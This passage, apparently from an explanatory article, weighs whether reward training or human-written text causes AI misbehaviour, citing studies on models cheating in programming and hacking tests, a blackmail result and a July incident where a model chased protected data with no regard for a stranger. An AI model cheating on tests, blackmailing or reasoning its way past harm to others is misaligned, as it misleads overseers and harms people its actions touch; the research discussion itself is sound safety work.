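Kutasov and colleagues' argument that rewards did not contribute is weaker. They gave several versions of a smaller model further reward training and found that the benefits of the documents lasted and that all the versions improved. But this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which ought to improve a model. The suspicion about reward training mostly concerns programming and other tasks where a model can gain by cheating, which the experiment didn't include. The researchers themselves say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

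Järviniemi and colleagues lean the other way on the July incident, suggesting that training may have favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. If the reward depends only on finding the protected data, a model gets no reward for considering how its actions affect a stranger. But the researchers call their evidence indirect, because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training. Human writing also contains many examples of people talking themselves into things, so a model could have learned the habit there.

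Reward training doesn't always make models behave worse. OpenAI's study rewarded mathematics, programming and reasoning without any safety training, and scores improved on every conversation test except blackmail. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues took a standard training mixture and added a small proportion of examples that rewarded beneficial traits. OpenAI reports that the benefits spread beyond those examples. In an earlier analysis of cheating in its hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training methods matter a good deal. That counts against the idea that capability alone causes cheating, but "training methods" includes documents, demonstrations and rewards, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

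The two causes may also work together. Other researchers have found that models which learn to cheat for rewards in realistic programming tasks then misbehave in other ways. Rewards would explain the cheating. The spread to other behaviour looks like emergent misalignment, which seems to result from human associations between one kind of wrongdoing and another. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases with either cause alone and in 30 per cent with both. Removing either cause would prevent nearly all the misbehaviour, so it would make no sense to attribute a separate share to each.

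To measure such an effect, researchers would have to vary the documents and the rewards separately in the same model. OpenAI varied the documents and followed the models through reward training, but gave all three versions the same rewards. Researchers can't remove human text altogether, because these models learn language from it. Developers could, however, train copies of one pretrained model with rewards that differ in how much they favour finishing a task by any means, then replay the July incident with each copy. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that the question be studied by researchers with detailed knowledge of the training, who are currently mostly at the companies that built the models.
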